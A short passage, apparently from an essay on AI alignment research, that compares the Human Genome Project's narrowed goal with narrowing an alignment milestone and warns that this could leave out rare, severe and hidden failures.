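The Human Genome Project's planners lost little by narrowing their goal, because the DNA they left out contained few genes. Narrowing an alignment milestone in a similar way could leave out the rare, severe and hidden failures that worry researchers most.
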